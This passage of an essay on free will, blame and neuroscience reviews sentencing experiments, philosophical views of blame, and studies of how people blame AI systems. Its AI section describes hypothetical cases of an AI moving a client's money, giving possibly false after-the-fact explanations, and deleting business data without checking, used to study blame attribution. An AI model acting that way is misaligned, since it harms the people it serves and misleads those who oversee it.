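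All the judges knew that the man had the disorder, so learning that something was wrong with him cannot explain the shorter sentences, as it might in many of the lay experiments. The judges may still have inferred from the biology that he had less control over himself than other psychopaths. If so, they were applying the ordinary legal standard to what they took to be new evidence about his capacities. Otherwise, they made the error Morse describes, despite their training.

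Either way, the reduction was about 8 per cent. The judges were given a biological explanation of why the man was as he was, and they still sentenced him to nearly 13 years in prison. Greene and Cohen would rightly object that a few paragraphs about a gene explain much less than a film of every neuron would, but judges in real cases do not have such a film.

### Shorter prison terms and longer hospital stays

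A judge who thinks an offender is less to blame but just as dangerous has to express both opinions in the length of a single prison term. In *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments*, Allen, Vold and colleagues (2019) therefore let participants set two terms. They asked 330 American adults, recruited online, to imagine sentencing a man guilty of sexual assault. Participants could give him up to four years in prison, followed by up to four years of involuntary hospital treatment.

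Some participants read that the man was healthy. Others read that psychologists had diagnosed an impulse control disorder, or that neurologists had found a large tumour in the part of his brain that controls impulses. They also learned whether treatment had worked. The table shows the average number of years they chose. The last column is the sum of the two terms.

| Offender | Prison | Hospital | Total |
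|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2.49 | 0.46 | 2.95 |
| Disorder, therapy succeeded | 1.39 | 1.27 | 2.66 |
| Disorder, therapy failed | 1.91 | 2.02 | 3.93 |
| Tumour, surgeons removed it | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| Tumour, inoperable | 1.21 | 2.59 | 3.80 |

Participants considered the man with a tumour less blameworthy than the man with a psychological diagnosis, and this explained his shorter prison term. They gave the man with an inoperable tumour less than half the healthy man's prison term, but would have confined him for almost a year longer in total. The total confinement depended more on whether treatment had worked than on whether neurologists or psychologists had explained the behaviour.

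The researchers had expected fear to explain the extra time in hospital, but participants did not consider the man with a tumour more dangerous than the man with the diagnosis. Participants may have felt that someone with a brain disease should get medical care. The extra time was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Johannes Fuss and colleagues, whom Allen and colleagues cite, likewise found that biological evidence lowered German judges' estimates of legal responsibility and raised their support for involuntary commitment.

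These results matter for the kind of court that Eagleman, and Greene and Cohen, recommend. A court that punishes people for what they deserve must release an offender once he has served a sentence proportionate to his guilt. If a court considers only whether an offender is still dangerous, it might never release a man with an inoperable tumour. An offender whose lawyer persuades such a court that his brain was to blame could be detained for longer than one who pleads guilty.

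Experiments with mock jurors have produced mixed results. Allen and colleagues describe one in which brain evidence led to fewer death sentences for offenders who seemed likely to reoffend, and another in which brain images led to more death sentences when the prosecution presented them. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, a review of such research, describes a further study in which testimony about damage to the prefrontal cortex changed neither verdicts nor sentences. The same scan can support a plea for mercy or a warning that the offender may reoffend, so it is not surprising that its effect depends on who presents it and why.

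### What lawyers do with brain evidence

Two American legal scholars have searched court records for real cases. Deborah Denno collected 800 criminal cases involving neuroscience from 1992 to 2012, and Nita Farahany more than 1,500 judicial opinions from 2005 to 2012 in which defendants relied on neuroscience or behavioural genetics. Such searches mostly find appealed cases, so they miss many trials and guilty pleas.

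*Forensic Value of Genetic Variants Associated with Anti-Social Behavior* estimates that lawyers present neurobiological evidence in 5 to 6 per cent of American murder trials and about 25 per cent of death penalty trials. Only about 15 per cent of the judicial opinions that discuss such evidence involve a defendant who had a brain scan or similar test.

Neuroscience is concentrated in capital cases for a practical reason. A lawyer whose client may be executed will look for anything that might save him, including a tumour like the one a medical examiner found in Charles Whitman, while the bookkeeper's lawyer would probably not order a scan in a case about 5,000 dollars. If neuroscience were changing how courts think about responsibility in general, one would expect it to appear in ordinary cases of theft and assault too.

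The prosecution could use the same evidence to argue that a defendant will always be dangerous. But *The United Nations convention on the rights of persons with disabilities* (2023) reports that judges have generally used neuroscience to reduce sentences. It adds that they are free to increase sentences on the same evidence, because the rules on what evidence courts may hear are loose at sentencing.

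Some developments since 2004, when Greene and Cohen published their forecast, look like the start of the change they predicted. Defendants regularly use brain evidence, and judges who accept it tend to be more lenient. In *Graham v. Florida* (2010), the US Supreme Court ruled out life without parole for juveniles who had not killed anyone, citing brain science among its reasons.

But in all these cases the argument depends on a difference between the offender and other people. A defence lawyer presents a scan to show that her client's brain is unlike other people's, and the Supreme Court was persuaded that adolescents are unlike adults. Greene and Cohen predicted that jurors would come to see sorting offenders in this way as pointless. Courts that reduce a sentence because of a tumour still sort offenders this way, and by implication hold those without tumours fully to blame.

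The growing use of brain evidence is weak support for the forecast and may count against it. Courts have treated neuroscience as Morse recommends, as one more source of evidence about what a defendant could understand and control. Greene and Cohen were right that it would change little in legal doctrine. Their larger prediction was about people who had grown up watching decisions form in the brain, and no such jurors exist yet. If a lawyer won a shorter sentence by showing the court a normal brain scan and arguing that the defendant's neurons had produced the crime, that would be an early sign that the prediction was coming true.

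## Does the practice of blame work only while people misunderstand it?

American lawyers have shown judges brain scans for decades, and courts still blame offenders, so blame does not seem to depend much on ignorance of the brain. But suppose reproach and resentment exist because they make people behave better, and have this effect only on people who don't think of them that way. The practical claim, that blame works only while those who take part misunderstand it, would then be true even if they understood the brain perfectly.

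The philosopher Bernard Williams hoped that ethical life could do without this kind of misunderstanding. In *The inevitability of inauthenticity*, Smyth quotes his wish that ethical "institutions and practices should be capable of becoming transparent". A practice is transparent in this sense if people can learn how it works and still carry on with it.

### Blame has to seem fair

Compatibilists often justify blame by its good effects, such as improving the wrongdoer's motives. Williams (1985), in *How Free Does the Will Need to Be?*, objected that blame often has these effects only if the person blamed thinks it is justified. If the bookkeeper thinks the client is blaming her unfairly, she will probably resent him and learn nothing. When she complains that his blame is unjustified, she does not mean that it won't work. So even if the purpose of blame is to change behaviour, this can't be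 obvious to the people whose behaviour it changes.

Williams thought such a justification best suits a society where one group understands what blame is for and another group has to change its behaviour. Smyth describes how a similar idea put Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer in an awkward position. They defended a version of utilitarianism that might do most good if only a few people believed it, and admitted that, arguably, they should not have written their chapter about it.

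### A reason he does not have yet

Williams also thought that blame rests partly on a fiction about reasons. In *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame* (1995), he held that a person has a reason to do something only if they could conclude, by reasoning soundly from their existing motives, that they should do it. These motives include values, attitudes and projects as well as desires.

John Gardner, a legal philosopher, quotes Williams's example of a man we blame for neglecting his wife, although he has no motivation to be concerned about her. When we tell him that he ought to have treated her better, we imply that he had a reason to, not merely that we wanted him to. If Williams is right about reasons, the man may have had no such reason.

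The blame can still help to give him a reason. If he cares what his sister thinks of him, her reproach may give him a motive to treat his wife better, and in time he may come to care about his wife for her own sake. Williams called this mechanism "proleptic", meaning that blame treats him as already having a reason that it helps to give him. He thought that blame recruits people in this way into a community that shares ethical reasons. Children join in the same way. They learn what blame is by being blamed before they fully understand what they did, so by later standards the first blame they receive is unjust. Miranda Fricker similarly argues in *What's the Point of Blame?* (2014) that the point of blame is to bring the wrongdoer's moral understanding closer to the blamer's.

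Williams held that blame can do this only because people don't see it as a device. They see it as a response to reasons the wrongdoer might have had, and he added that they are right much of the time. The bookkeeper, for example, probably cared at least a little about people who trusted her. She could have decided to leave the money alone by thinking harder about what she already valued, so people can blame her without pretending she had a reason she lacked.

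Many people fall somewhere between her and the husband. Bagley points out in *Properly Proleptic Blame* that someone's attitudes can support several conclusions that weigh the same considerations differently. There may then be no fact about how much reason the person had. A man who loves both his wife and his work might not have settled how much her loneliness counts against a promotion. When his wife blames him, she presses him to settle it, and she need not pretend that he already had.

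The fiction also seems unnecessary in the husband's case. His sister could say, "You are hurting her, and I can't respect you while you do it." This is true and appeals to the same motive. It may have less force than telling him that he had a reason all along, but it would still work if he knew why she said it. Neither version would work on someone who doesn't care what others think of him. Ng (2022), in *Blame Without Reasons*, describes the resulting tension: Williams limits blame to reasons a person might come to have, while most people think blame reaches further.

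None of these difficulties comes from neuroscience. Williams thought choice, decision and intentional action were compatible with any physical explanation anyone might find, and he concluded that "the will is as free as it needs to be." He wanted people to revise their ethical ideas to be truthful about what they already knew of their own psychology, and he expected the revised ideas to fit whatever scientists discovered.

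### Smilansky's useful illusion

Saul Smilansky thinks that the illusion goes deeper and that people are mostly better off with it. In *Free Will, Fundamental Dualism, and the Centrality Of Illusion*, he also defends fundamental dualism, the view that compatibilists and incompatibilists are both partly right. For Smilansky, the question about free will is what kind of control people have. The bookkeeper had ordinary control, because she could think about the theft and decide against it. It would be wrong to treat her like someone who could not. But she did not control what made her the kind of person who would go ahead. Some forms of blame and desert also require this ultimate control, which nobody has.

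His second view, illusionism, is that most people falsely believe they have ultimate control and that this belief does more good than harm. He gives several reasons in *Free Will and Illusion* (2000). People are horrified when a court punishes an innocent person, and he fears they would be less horrified if they thought the guilty didn't ultimately deserve punishment either. Without the belief, people might also feel less remorse. The bookkeeper, for example, might find it easier to excuse herself if she believed that, given who she was, the theft was bound to happen.

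Critics find this uncomfortable. *Is Free Will a Necessary Fiction?* says that Smilansky treats disbelief in free will the way editors treat shameful episodes that they cut from school history books for fear of demoralising pupils. Such a policy looks unstable, because pupils can find other books and anyone can read Smilansky's work. It also looks unfair, since a prisoner may spend ten years in a cell partly because his judges hold a belief that a philosopher knows to be false and would rather not correct.

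Smilansky replies to the first objection that he isn't asking anyone to spread the illusion. People already have it and have motives for keeping it, so no one has to conspire to maintain it. He largely concedes the second objection. In his view, even a guilty criminal is ultimately a victim of circumstances he did not choose, and punishing him is in that respect unjust. But Smilansky adds that ordinary control still separates the guilty from the innocent, and that a community would fail to respect people if it ignored this difference.

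The answer about stability fits the evidence fairly well, since the arguments against free will in Genschow and colleagues' meta-analysis changed people's beliefs only modestly. But the same experiments give little support to the idea that the illusion is necessary. The researchers could not show any effect on cheating or helpfulness, though the changes in belief may have been too small to reveal one. It is also uncertain whether most people have the illusion, since many people asked about Jill called her choice of button free while accepting that her brain had already determined it.

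Smilansky's concern for the innocent also seems to need less than ultimate control. The fact that a man did not commit a theft is enough to make imprisoning him for it outrageous, and Smilansky accepts that this difference between the man and the thief is real. He would reply that the difference is too shallow to support so strong a concern. That may be so, but a prisoner could still ask why he should suffer to make up for its shallowness, especially when nobody has told him about it.

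### Knowing what blame is for

Matthieu Queloz tries to show that blame can have a hidden function without resting on a false belief. His argument in *The Self-Effacing Functionality of Blame* (2021) starts from the same observation as Williams's, and goes roughly as follows:

1. Blame is useful because it leads people to share moral standards and live up to them.
2. It does this only if the wrongdoer can see it as a response to what she did. If the bookkeeper thinks that the client is merely trying to adjust her behaviour, she will feel manipulated.
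3. So blame is useful only if people blame for moral reasons, such as that she betrayed his trust, and not for the sake of its usefulness.

Queloz calls this usefulness self-effacing. It explains why people have a practice of blaming, but it does not justify any particular case of blame. The client is right to blame the bookkeeper if she betrayed him, whether or not blaming her will improve her.

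The argument depends on the difference between not knowing what blame is for and not blaming for that purpose. Someone who reads that laughing together strengthens friendships can go on laughing because a joke is funny. He would have a problem only if he began to laugh in order to strengthen his friendships. When Williams wrote that people must not understand blame as a device, he could have meant that they must not know it is one or that they must not use it as one, but his argument establishes only the second. The client could know as much as Queloz does about what blame is for and still be angry about his money.

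Smyth is less hopeful. He thinks that people tend to lose a commitment when they look at it from outside and ask what good it does. He uses an example from the philosopher Edward Craig, in which a group of poor and endangered people make someone king to keep them safe. When a rebellion breaks out, the king orders them to fight. If they are loyal only because they want to be safe, they should leave, and then the king can protect nobody. So he needs subjects whose loyalty does not depend on remembering why they wanted a king.

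The soldiers face a sharper conflict than the client. Their reason for having a king is also a reason to desert him, and they may die if they stay. If the client learns that the bookkeeper has died, the purpose of blame gives him no reason to keep blaming her, but it also gives him hardly any reason to stop. Queloz's answer therefore seems more convincing for blame than for loyalty to a king.

It has two limits, however. First, learning what a practice is for strengthens it only if the purpose is decent. If a historian showed that employers' indignation about petty theft had mainly served to keep servants frightened and badly paid, employers would have good reason to distrust it. Second, usefulness cannot make a bad moral reason good, so Pereboom can agree with Queloz about what blame does and still deny that anyone deserves it.

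### Choosing not to look

In *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), the political philosopher Ian Carter gives a reason for refusing some knowledge even when it is available. He asks in what sense people are equal, since they differ in rationality, self-control and every other capacity that might earn them respect. A common answer, from John Rawls, is that everyone whose capacities reach a certain minimum could have the same moral status, just as all the points in a circle are equally inside it even though some are closer to the centre.

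But then it is unclear why anyone should care whether a person is inside the circle and ignore her distance from the centre. Carter answers that respecting people means treating them as "opaque". Once someone has reached the minimum, others should attend only to her outward features as an agent and not look inside to grade her capacities.

Suppose two bookkeepers have each stolen 5,000 dollars, and a brain test could score their self-control out of 100, with 50 as the minimum for responsibility. The first would score 52 and the second 90. A court that respected opacity would order the test only if it had some evidence that one of them fell below 50, and it would not adjust their sentences to their scores. This would spare both of them a demeaning assessment, and nobody would officially certify the first as weak-willed, which employers and the police might hold against her for the rest of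 her life.

It also has a drawback. The first bookkeeper found resisting much harder, and Eagleman would call it unfair to ignore that. Carter's idea seems weaker here than it is for equal rights. Refusing to rank citizens by self-control before letting them vote respects all of them, but refusing to hear that a defendant struggled may harm the person it is meant to protect. If a court let defendants ask for the test themselves, and everyone with a low score did, judges would start to assume that anyone who didn't ask had a high score, and nobody could remain opaque by keeping quiet.

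Critics have objected that Carter's principle would forbid ordinary judgements about what people can do. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, replies by distinguishing what individuals should do from what the state should do. In one version of his view, individuals should refrain from grading each other's basic capacities as agents but may grade other capacities, while the state should also refrain from grading some of those. A firm could still check whether an applicant can keep accounts. Christopher Bennett, in *Intrusive Intervention and Opacity Respect*, uses the idea to argue that forcing offenders to undergo brain interventions is disrespectful. He would presumably object if a court made the bookkeeper take a drug to weaken temptation, even if the drug was harmless and effective.

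In *Basic Equality Revisited* (2021), Carter says that there can be moral reasons to consider only whether people reach the minimum, without denying that they differ above it. A judge can know that the two bookkeepers probably differ, choose not to find out how much, and explain her decision to both of them. This doesn't require anyone to believe something false, and the practice would still work if everyone knew that her ignorance was chosen. It therefore meets Williams's demand for transparency and doesn't support the practical claim.

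### Treating crime like a disease

Someone who concludes that nobody deserves blame still has to decide what to do about theft and violence. Pereboom, whose four cases about Plum led him to reject deserved blame, compares dangerous offenders to people with dangerous diseases. A man who has caught Ebola has done nothing to deserve confinement, but a state may isolate him to protect others. It may not make him suffer or hold him longer than necessary, and it should try to cure him. Gregg Caruso has extended this quarantine model into a broader public health approach that gives priority to preventing crime by changing the social conditions that lead to it.

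Under this model, a court would probably forbid the bookkeeper to handle other people's money and might help her with her debts, but it would not send her to prison. The model would work without anyone holding a false belief, so it fully meets Williams's standard of transparency. The philosopher Kelly McCormick asked whether the model is an ideal that would require a radical overhaul of how societies respond to crime. Caruso (2023) maintains that it is still the best alternative to retributive punishment.

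Doctors isolate people before they infect anyone, so the comparison with disease raises the question of why a state should wait for a crime. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 bookkeepers will steal, and that a test identifies 90 of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones. Of the 585 people it flags, 495 would never have stolen anything. Supporters of the model can reply that the test is far too inaccurate to justify restricting anyone's freedom. But that objection would no longer apply if the test became accurate enough, whereas someone who believes in desert could still say that the 90 future thieves had not done anything yet.

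Excuses would also work differently in a system without desert. If the bookkeeper stole because of a forged letter or a threat, her circumstances explain the theft and she probably won't steal again, so a court will be lenient whether it considers desert or danger. An impulse control disorder makes her less to blame but more likely to reoffend. Participants in Allen and colleagues' experiment gave offenders with such a disorder shorter prison terms. A court that considered only danger would have no reason to shorten their terms, and would still have a reason to confine them for longer.

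The law already does this to some people it declines to blame. In 1975, police in Washington, DC, arrested Michael Jones for trying to steal a jacket, an offence with a maximum sentence of one year. The court found him not guilty by reason of insanity and sent him to a psychiatric hospital. In *Jones v. United States* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that the hospital could hold him for longer than he could have been imprisoned if convicted, until he had regained his sanity or was no longer dangerous.

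Pereboom and Caruso can say that Jones would have fared better under their model, because it allows confinement only to prevent a serious danger and requires the least restrictive measure that will do so. A man who might steal another jacket would go free. But a violent man whom nobody can cure would stay confined for life, though in more comfortable surroundings than most prisons offer.

This model would make the objective attitude official policy. Strawson doubted that people could live with that attitude all the time, though an institution might manage it more easily. The difficulty is that a court that treats the bookkeeper as the source of a risk needs her to explain herself or apologise only as evidence of what she will do next.

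### Holding people responsible without resentment

Hanna Pickard's alternative, in *Responsibility without Blame* (2014), keeps that conversation. It draws on the treatment of people with personality disorders, who often harm themselves or others. Clinicians have to hold these patients responsible, because patients who think they can't control what they do have little reason to try to change. But blaming them makes treatment less likely to succeed.

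Pickard resolves the dilemma by distinguishing two kinds of blame. Detached blame is the judgement that someone is blameworthy. Affective blame adds anger, resentment or contempt, and the blamer's sense of being entitled to them. Only affective blame interferes with treatment. A clinician can tell a patient, without hostility, that he knew what he was doing when he smashed a window, that he had some control over it, and that he must help to pay for the glass. She finds this easier when she keeps his history in mind, because it makes her feel compassion even though it does not excuse him.

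On the broad definition, which counts judgement and treatment as forms of blame, Pickard's clinicians still blame their patients, but without resentment. Her view therefore keeps more of ordinary practice than its title suggests, and much more than the quarantine model does.

Pickard's account of clinical practice also bears on the practical claim. The clinicians in it know a good deal about why their patients behave as they do, and still hold them to account. If the patients change as a result, accountability can work among people who understand it. But the account is philosophical, not a trial comparing patients whom clinicians resent with patients they don't, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The kind of knowledge may matter too. The clinicians in Lebowitz and Ahn's studies felt less empathy for patients after a biological explanation than after one about the patients' lives, so seeing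 a patient's brain scan might not help a clinician put her anger aside the way learning about his childhood does.

A clinician also finds it easier than a victim to do without resentment, because the wrong wasn't done to her. The bookkeeper's client has lost 5,000 dollars to someone he trusted, and it would be too much to demand that he feel no anger. But Pickard recommends the clinical approach for criminal justice, where those in charge are not the victims either. A judge could tell the bookkeeper that she did wrong and could have stopped, order her to repay the money, and ask what she will do the next time she can't pay her rent.

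## Do people blame machines because they cannot see how they work?

Machines are a simpler test case than Pickard's patients for whether knowledge and blame can go together. An engineer can explain a small program completely, and few people think a program has a self apart from its mechanism. According to the psychological claim, people blame less once they see the mechanism behind an act. If so, they should blame a machine less once someone tells them how it works.

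The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum expected something like this in 1966, when he described ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist. ELIZA looked for a keyword in what the user had typed and turned the user's own words into a question. Weizenbaum remarked that such programs can dazzle even experienced observers, but that a program's "magic crumbles away" once someone explains its workings plainly enough. He later told a story that fits this remark badly. His secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. (People also want privacy when they write in a diary, so she need not have thought that ELIZA had a mind.)

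Explaining ELIZA shows people that it consists of rules and lets them work out how it will answer "I am unhappy". The psychologist Adam Waytz and colleagues (2010) found that people credited devices with more of a mind when the devices were unpredictable, which suggests that being able to predict a machine matters. But a device can be unpredictable even to someone who knows how it works, as a pair of dice is.

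In an experiment by Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds (2006), people working with a robot blamed it more when it acted more autonomously. When the robot explained its behaviour, they blamed the other people involved less but did not blame the robot any less.

### Five minutes on how a language model works

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing Weizenbaum's remark, using current systems. The researchers made three videos, each less than five minutes long, about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They based the videos on Dennett's three stances. One presented the models as machines and explained how they produce text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit. The third presented them as companions with agency and intentions.

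In November 2024 the researchers showed these videos to American adults with no special knowledge of AI, while a fourth group watched no video. All 470 participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers sorted the capacities into three categories based on how their ratings correlated.

| Average rating | Companion video | Other three groups |
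|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned. The machine video did not lower the ratings, so people who had just heard how a language model produces text attributed about as much mind to it as people who had heard nothing.

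This is weaker evidence against Weizenbaum than it may seem. Intentions, beliefs and free will were all in the emotional group, where the average was already close to the bottom of the scale without the companion video. The machine video could hardly persuade people to give up a view that most of them did not hold. The cognitive ratings had more room to fall, but that group included "doing computations" and "remembering things", and learning how a computer works gives people no reason to deny that it computes. Weizenbaum's explanation also let people predict ELIZA's next answer, which the video could not do for a chatbot.

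The companion group provides better evidence. All three videos contained the same short account of how language models learn from data. People in the companion group therefore heard part of the mechanism, yet they attributed more mind to the models than people who had heard none of it. The message about companionship evidently had more effect than the account of training.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 people, which also showed that descriptions affect how people see AI. People attributed more mind to an AI described as sentient, meaning able to feel, than to one described as autonomous. The autonomous description made AI seem more threatening. People's beliefs about a machine's mind therefore depend partly on what others tell them about it, not just on gaps in their knowledge of how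 it works.

### Trusting a machine that contradicts itself

The machine and tool videos did change other attitudes. People who watched the tool video trusted the models' output more than those who watched the companion video (4.77 against 4.31). Both the tool group (5.39) and the machine group (5.15) felt more confident than the no-video group (4.70) that they could get a model to do what they wanted. The machine group also felt more positive about language models than the no-video group did (4.98 against 4.48). Learning about the mechanism seems to have made people more comfortable with the technology rather than destroying its appeal.

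Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities. The companion video again raised the ratings. Participants also answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach, with help from an invented system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contained a contradiction, such as saying that divers can visit a sunken city where the authorities have banned diving.

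Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75 per cent of the time, whichever video they had watched. They did notice contradictions, agreeing with 85 per cent of consistent answers but only 62 per cent of inconsistent ones. The drop was largest in the machine group, from 87 to 57 per cent. So the mechanistic video probably made people read more critically, even though it did not change what they believed about the models' minds.

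Using Theta may also have affected those beliefs. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who rated the models after using Theta gave lower cognitive ratings than those who rated them before (5.41 against 5.83). The tool group showed a similar difference, but the difference was not reliable across all the groups together, so this result is only suggestive. If it holds up, watching a machine contradict itself lowers people's opinion of its mind more than learning how it works does. Malfunction also seems to matter more than mechanism when people judge each other.

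We can learn little from a single short video about the effects of years of familiarity. The researchers measured the video's effects immediately, could not check how closely people had watched, and asked about mental capacities rather than blame. Average cognitive ratings did fall from 5.58 to 5.22 between the two experiments, which the researchers think may reflect growing familiarity. But they screened the first group by asking how much they knew about AI and the second by asking how often they used language models, so the groups may have differed from the start.

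### What the robot knew

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) studied what makes people blame a machine by comparing a robot with a human and a company. They analysed answers from 513 Americans, who each read one version of a story about a farm where Jarvis uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting firm or a robot with artificial intelligence "who can take his own decisions", and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Then either a dry season leaves many people seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers.

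Blame depended most on whether Jarvis knew, which accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, while the kind of agent accounted for about 4 per cent. People blamed the robot somewhat less than the employee in most versions, but they excused the robot for the same reason as the employee, that it had not known.

To test whether participants meant literally that a robot can know something, Stuart and Kneer also offered them more cautious wordings, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution, or "knew" in quotation marks. Participants did not favour these wordings any more for the robot than for the employee. But the story stated that Jarvis knew, so their answers may show only that they accepted the story.

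Unexpectedly, when the robot knew about the pollution, people blamed it less if the fertiliser made people ill than if the rain prevented any harm. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.047). The same pattern appeared when the robot didn't know, but that could easily be chance. Stuart and Kneer suspect that when people fall ill, participants look for a human who is really responsible. When nobody is hurt, participants have less need to find one and may blame the robot more readily.

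The story did not describe how the robot worked, so it can't show how an explanation would have affected blame, but it does suggest what kind of explanation would matter. People would probably blame the robot less if an engineer showed that its sensors could not detect the pollution, because they would conclude that it hadn't known. But if she showed how its circuits stored the information that the groundwater was at risk, they might blame it just as much.

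### An explanation can make a machine look worse

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, go further and argue that explaining a machine's decisions could increase blame. They discuss programs that most people cannot understand and that decide who gets a job interview or medical help. Many researchers hope that having such programs explain their decisions would make it easier to hold the people behind the programs responsible.

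Some programs are simple enough for a person to follow each step. For the rest, engineers often add an explanation after the decision. If a program assesses an applicant, for example, the explanation might identify the fact about her that counted most, or what would have had to be different for her to succeed. Lima and colleagues point out that this resembles a person giving reasons. On Scanlon's account, people blame someone by responding to the reasons she acted on. So a program that seems to give reasons may seem like something people can blame, and more capable and intentional than one that comes with no explanation.

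Suppose an AI system keeps the firm's books and moves the client's 5,000 dollars. If an engineer gave the client a list of every calculation the system performed, the client would probably learn nothing relevant to blame. But if the system reported that it had chosen his account because he seldom reads his statements, he might well be angrier. The list is a mechanistic explanation, and the report is at least phrased as an intentional one. Whether explaining a machine reduces blame may therefore depend on which kind of explanation people get.

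The report could also be false. Lima and colleagues cite research showing that explanations added afterwards are often nonsensical, so the client could be angry about a reason that played no part in what the system did.

In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), three of these researchers, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, tested the effect of explanations in three studies with 1,153 participants in all. Simple explanations did not change how much people blamed AI systems, their developers or their users. That result supports neither Weizenbaum's expectation nor the worry that explained systems will attract more blame. It also differs from Kim and Hinds's finding that a robot's explanations reduced blame of the people around it.

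The content of an explanation did matter when it was plainly discriminatory. When the explanation was that the system had based its decision on someone's race or gender, participants blamed the developers and users more, but did not blame the system more. People would presumably put more of the blame on a human manager who gave such a reason. Participants apparently treated the explanation as evidence about the people who had made and used the system.

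The best predictor of whether participants blamed the system was whether they thought blaming a machine made sense at all. Those who thought it made sense blamed the system about as much as they blamed the people, and the others did not blame it. This nearly restates the result, since anyone who thinks machines are the wrong sort of thing to blame will naturally not blame one. Lima and colleagues had planned a more informative test, which was to vary how autonomous the system seemed, but their description did not change how autonomous participants thought it was. They then looked for an answer in participants' written justifications for their ratings.

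### Working alongside an AI

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, had more success with autonomy. They ran four experiments, none of them preregistered, with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank and had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. The story didn't indicate which member was at fault. The first member was always human, and the second was either another human or an AI system. Participants rated the first member's responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100.

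People held a human team member more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was another person. When they imagined discriminatory lending by a team that included an employee called Jo, they gave Jo an average of 64 points of responsibility if she worked with an AI and 55 if she worked with a colleague. When they imagined being on the team themselves, they gave themselves 56 points with an AI and 45 with a colleague. The difference was between 7 and about 14 points in every experiment, and it was no larger for serious harm than for a filing error.

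In one experiment participants also rated each member's autonomy, and they rated the AI's much lower. This difference statistically accounted for about 44 per cent of the shift in responsibility. Nyilasy and colleagues explain that an AI can act only within the limits set by its programming, training data and safeguards, and that people seem to know this. In another experiment participants rated how well the other member could tell right from wrong, understand feelings, remember and plan. They rated the AI lower than a human colleague, but these ratings did not explain the shift.

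People who believe that a program can only do what its makers allow have a rough theory of how machines work, and they appear to blame machines less, which gives the psychological claim some support. But the researchers did not change anyone's belief about programming. They also measured perceived autonomy just after responsibility, with similar sliders, so someone who had already decided that the human was responsible might have rated her as more autonomous to match. Participants also gave the employee, who had programmed nothing, responsibility that they might have preferred to give to the programmers or the bank, which the slider did not include.

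People still put some of the blame on the AI, giving it about 36 points out of 100 in the story about Jo.

### Mock jurors and a deleted file

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how 199 American mock jurors divide fault when they can blame more than two parties. Each participant judged two of four cases involving generative AI. In one, a fraudster clones a voice to fake a kidnapping. In the other three, an AI system harms someone with a weight-loss plan, leaks a manuscript or destroys business data. Participants divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. The instructions defined fault in legal terms, such as failing to take reasonable care.

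Of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both cases, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Participants faulted the AI much more often for the leaked manuscript (40 per cent of judgements) and the lost data (37 per cent) than for the fake kidnapping (16 per cent) and the weight-loss plan (10 per cent).

Their comments show that people can apply the same idea about programming in different ways. Two participants both knew that they were judging a computer system. One gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for the lost data and focused on what it should have done, writing that it had deleted the files "without checking with anyone first". The other gave it 35 per cent and focused on who had set its limits, reasoning that "it can only do that if the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

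The jurors also rated the ability of the AI systems they use in daily life to plan, control themselves and feel pain or pleasure. Jurors who saw more of a mind in these systems assigned barely more fault to the AI in the cases (correlations of 0.12 for planning and self-control and 0.11 for feeling, neither distinguishable from zero). The link might have been stronger if Nguyen and colleagues had asked about the systems in the cases. But the result agrees with the experiments on bank teams, where general beliefs about an AI's mind also did not explain whom people held responsible.

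This seems to conflict with the story about Jarvis, where blame depended heavily on what the robot knew. The conflict disappears if people consider the particular act when they assign blame. A juror can think that a system had the information it needed and should have checked before deleting anything, without thinking that it feels pain. If so, the ratings that Chen and colleagues collected may be a poor guide to blame. A video could persuade people that language models have no feelings and leave them just as ready to blame a model for deleting their files.

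In the next stage, the researchers told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. If blaming the AI were only a way of blaming the company behind it, the company should have received the AI's whole share. But in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user ended up with more fault than before. One participant first gave the victim 10 per cent, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. Without the AI, they gave the victim 25, the company 30 and the user 45, so the company's share fell even though the AI's 15 per cent had to be reassigned.

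Most of these changes are less striking than that one, because a juror who keeps the three remaining shares in proportion must raise all of them. The victim or the user took on more than a proportional share in 26 of the 95 judgements. Still, many of these jurors had treated the AI as a separate party, since they did not return all of its fault to the company when they had to remove it.

### Knowing that it is only a machine

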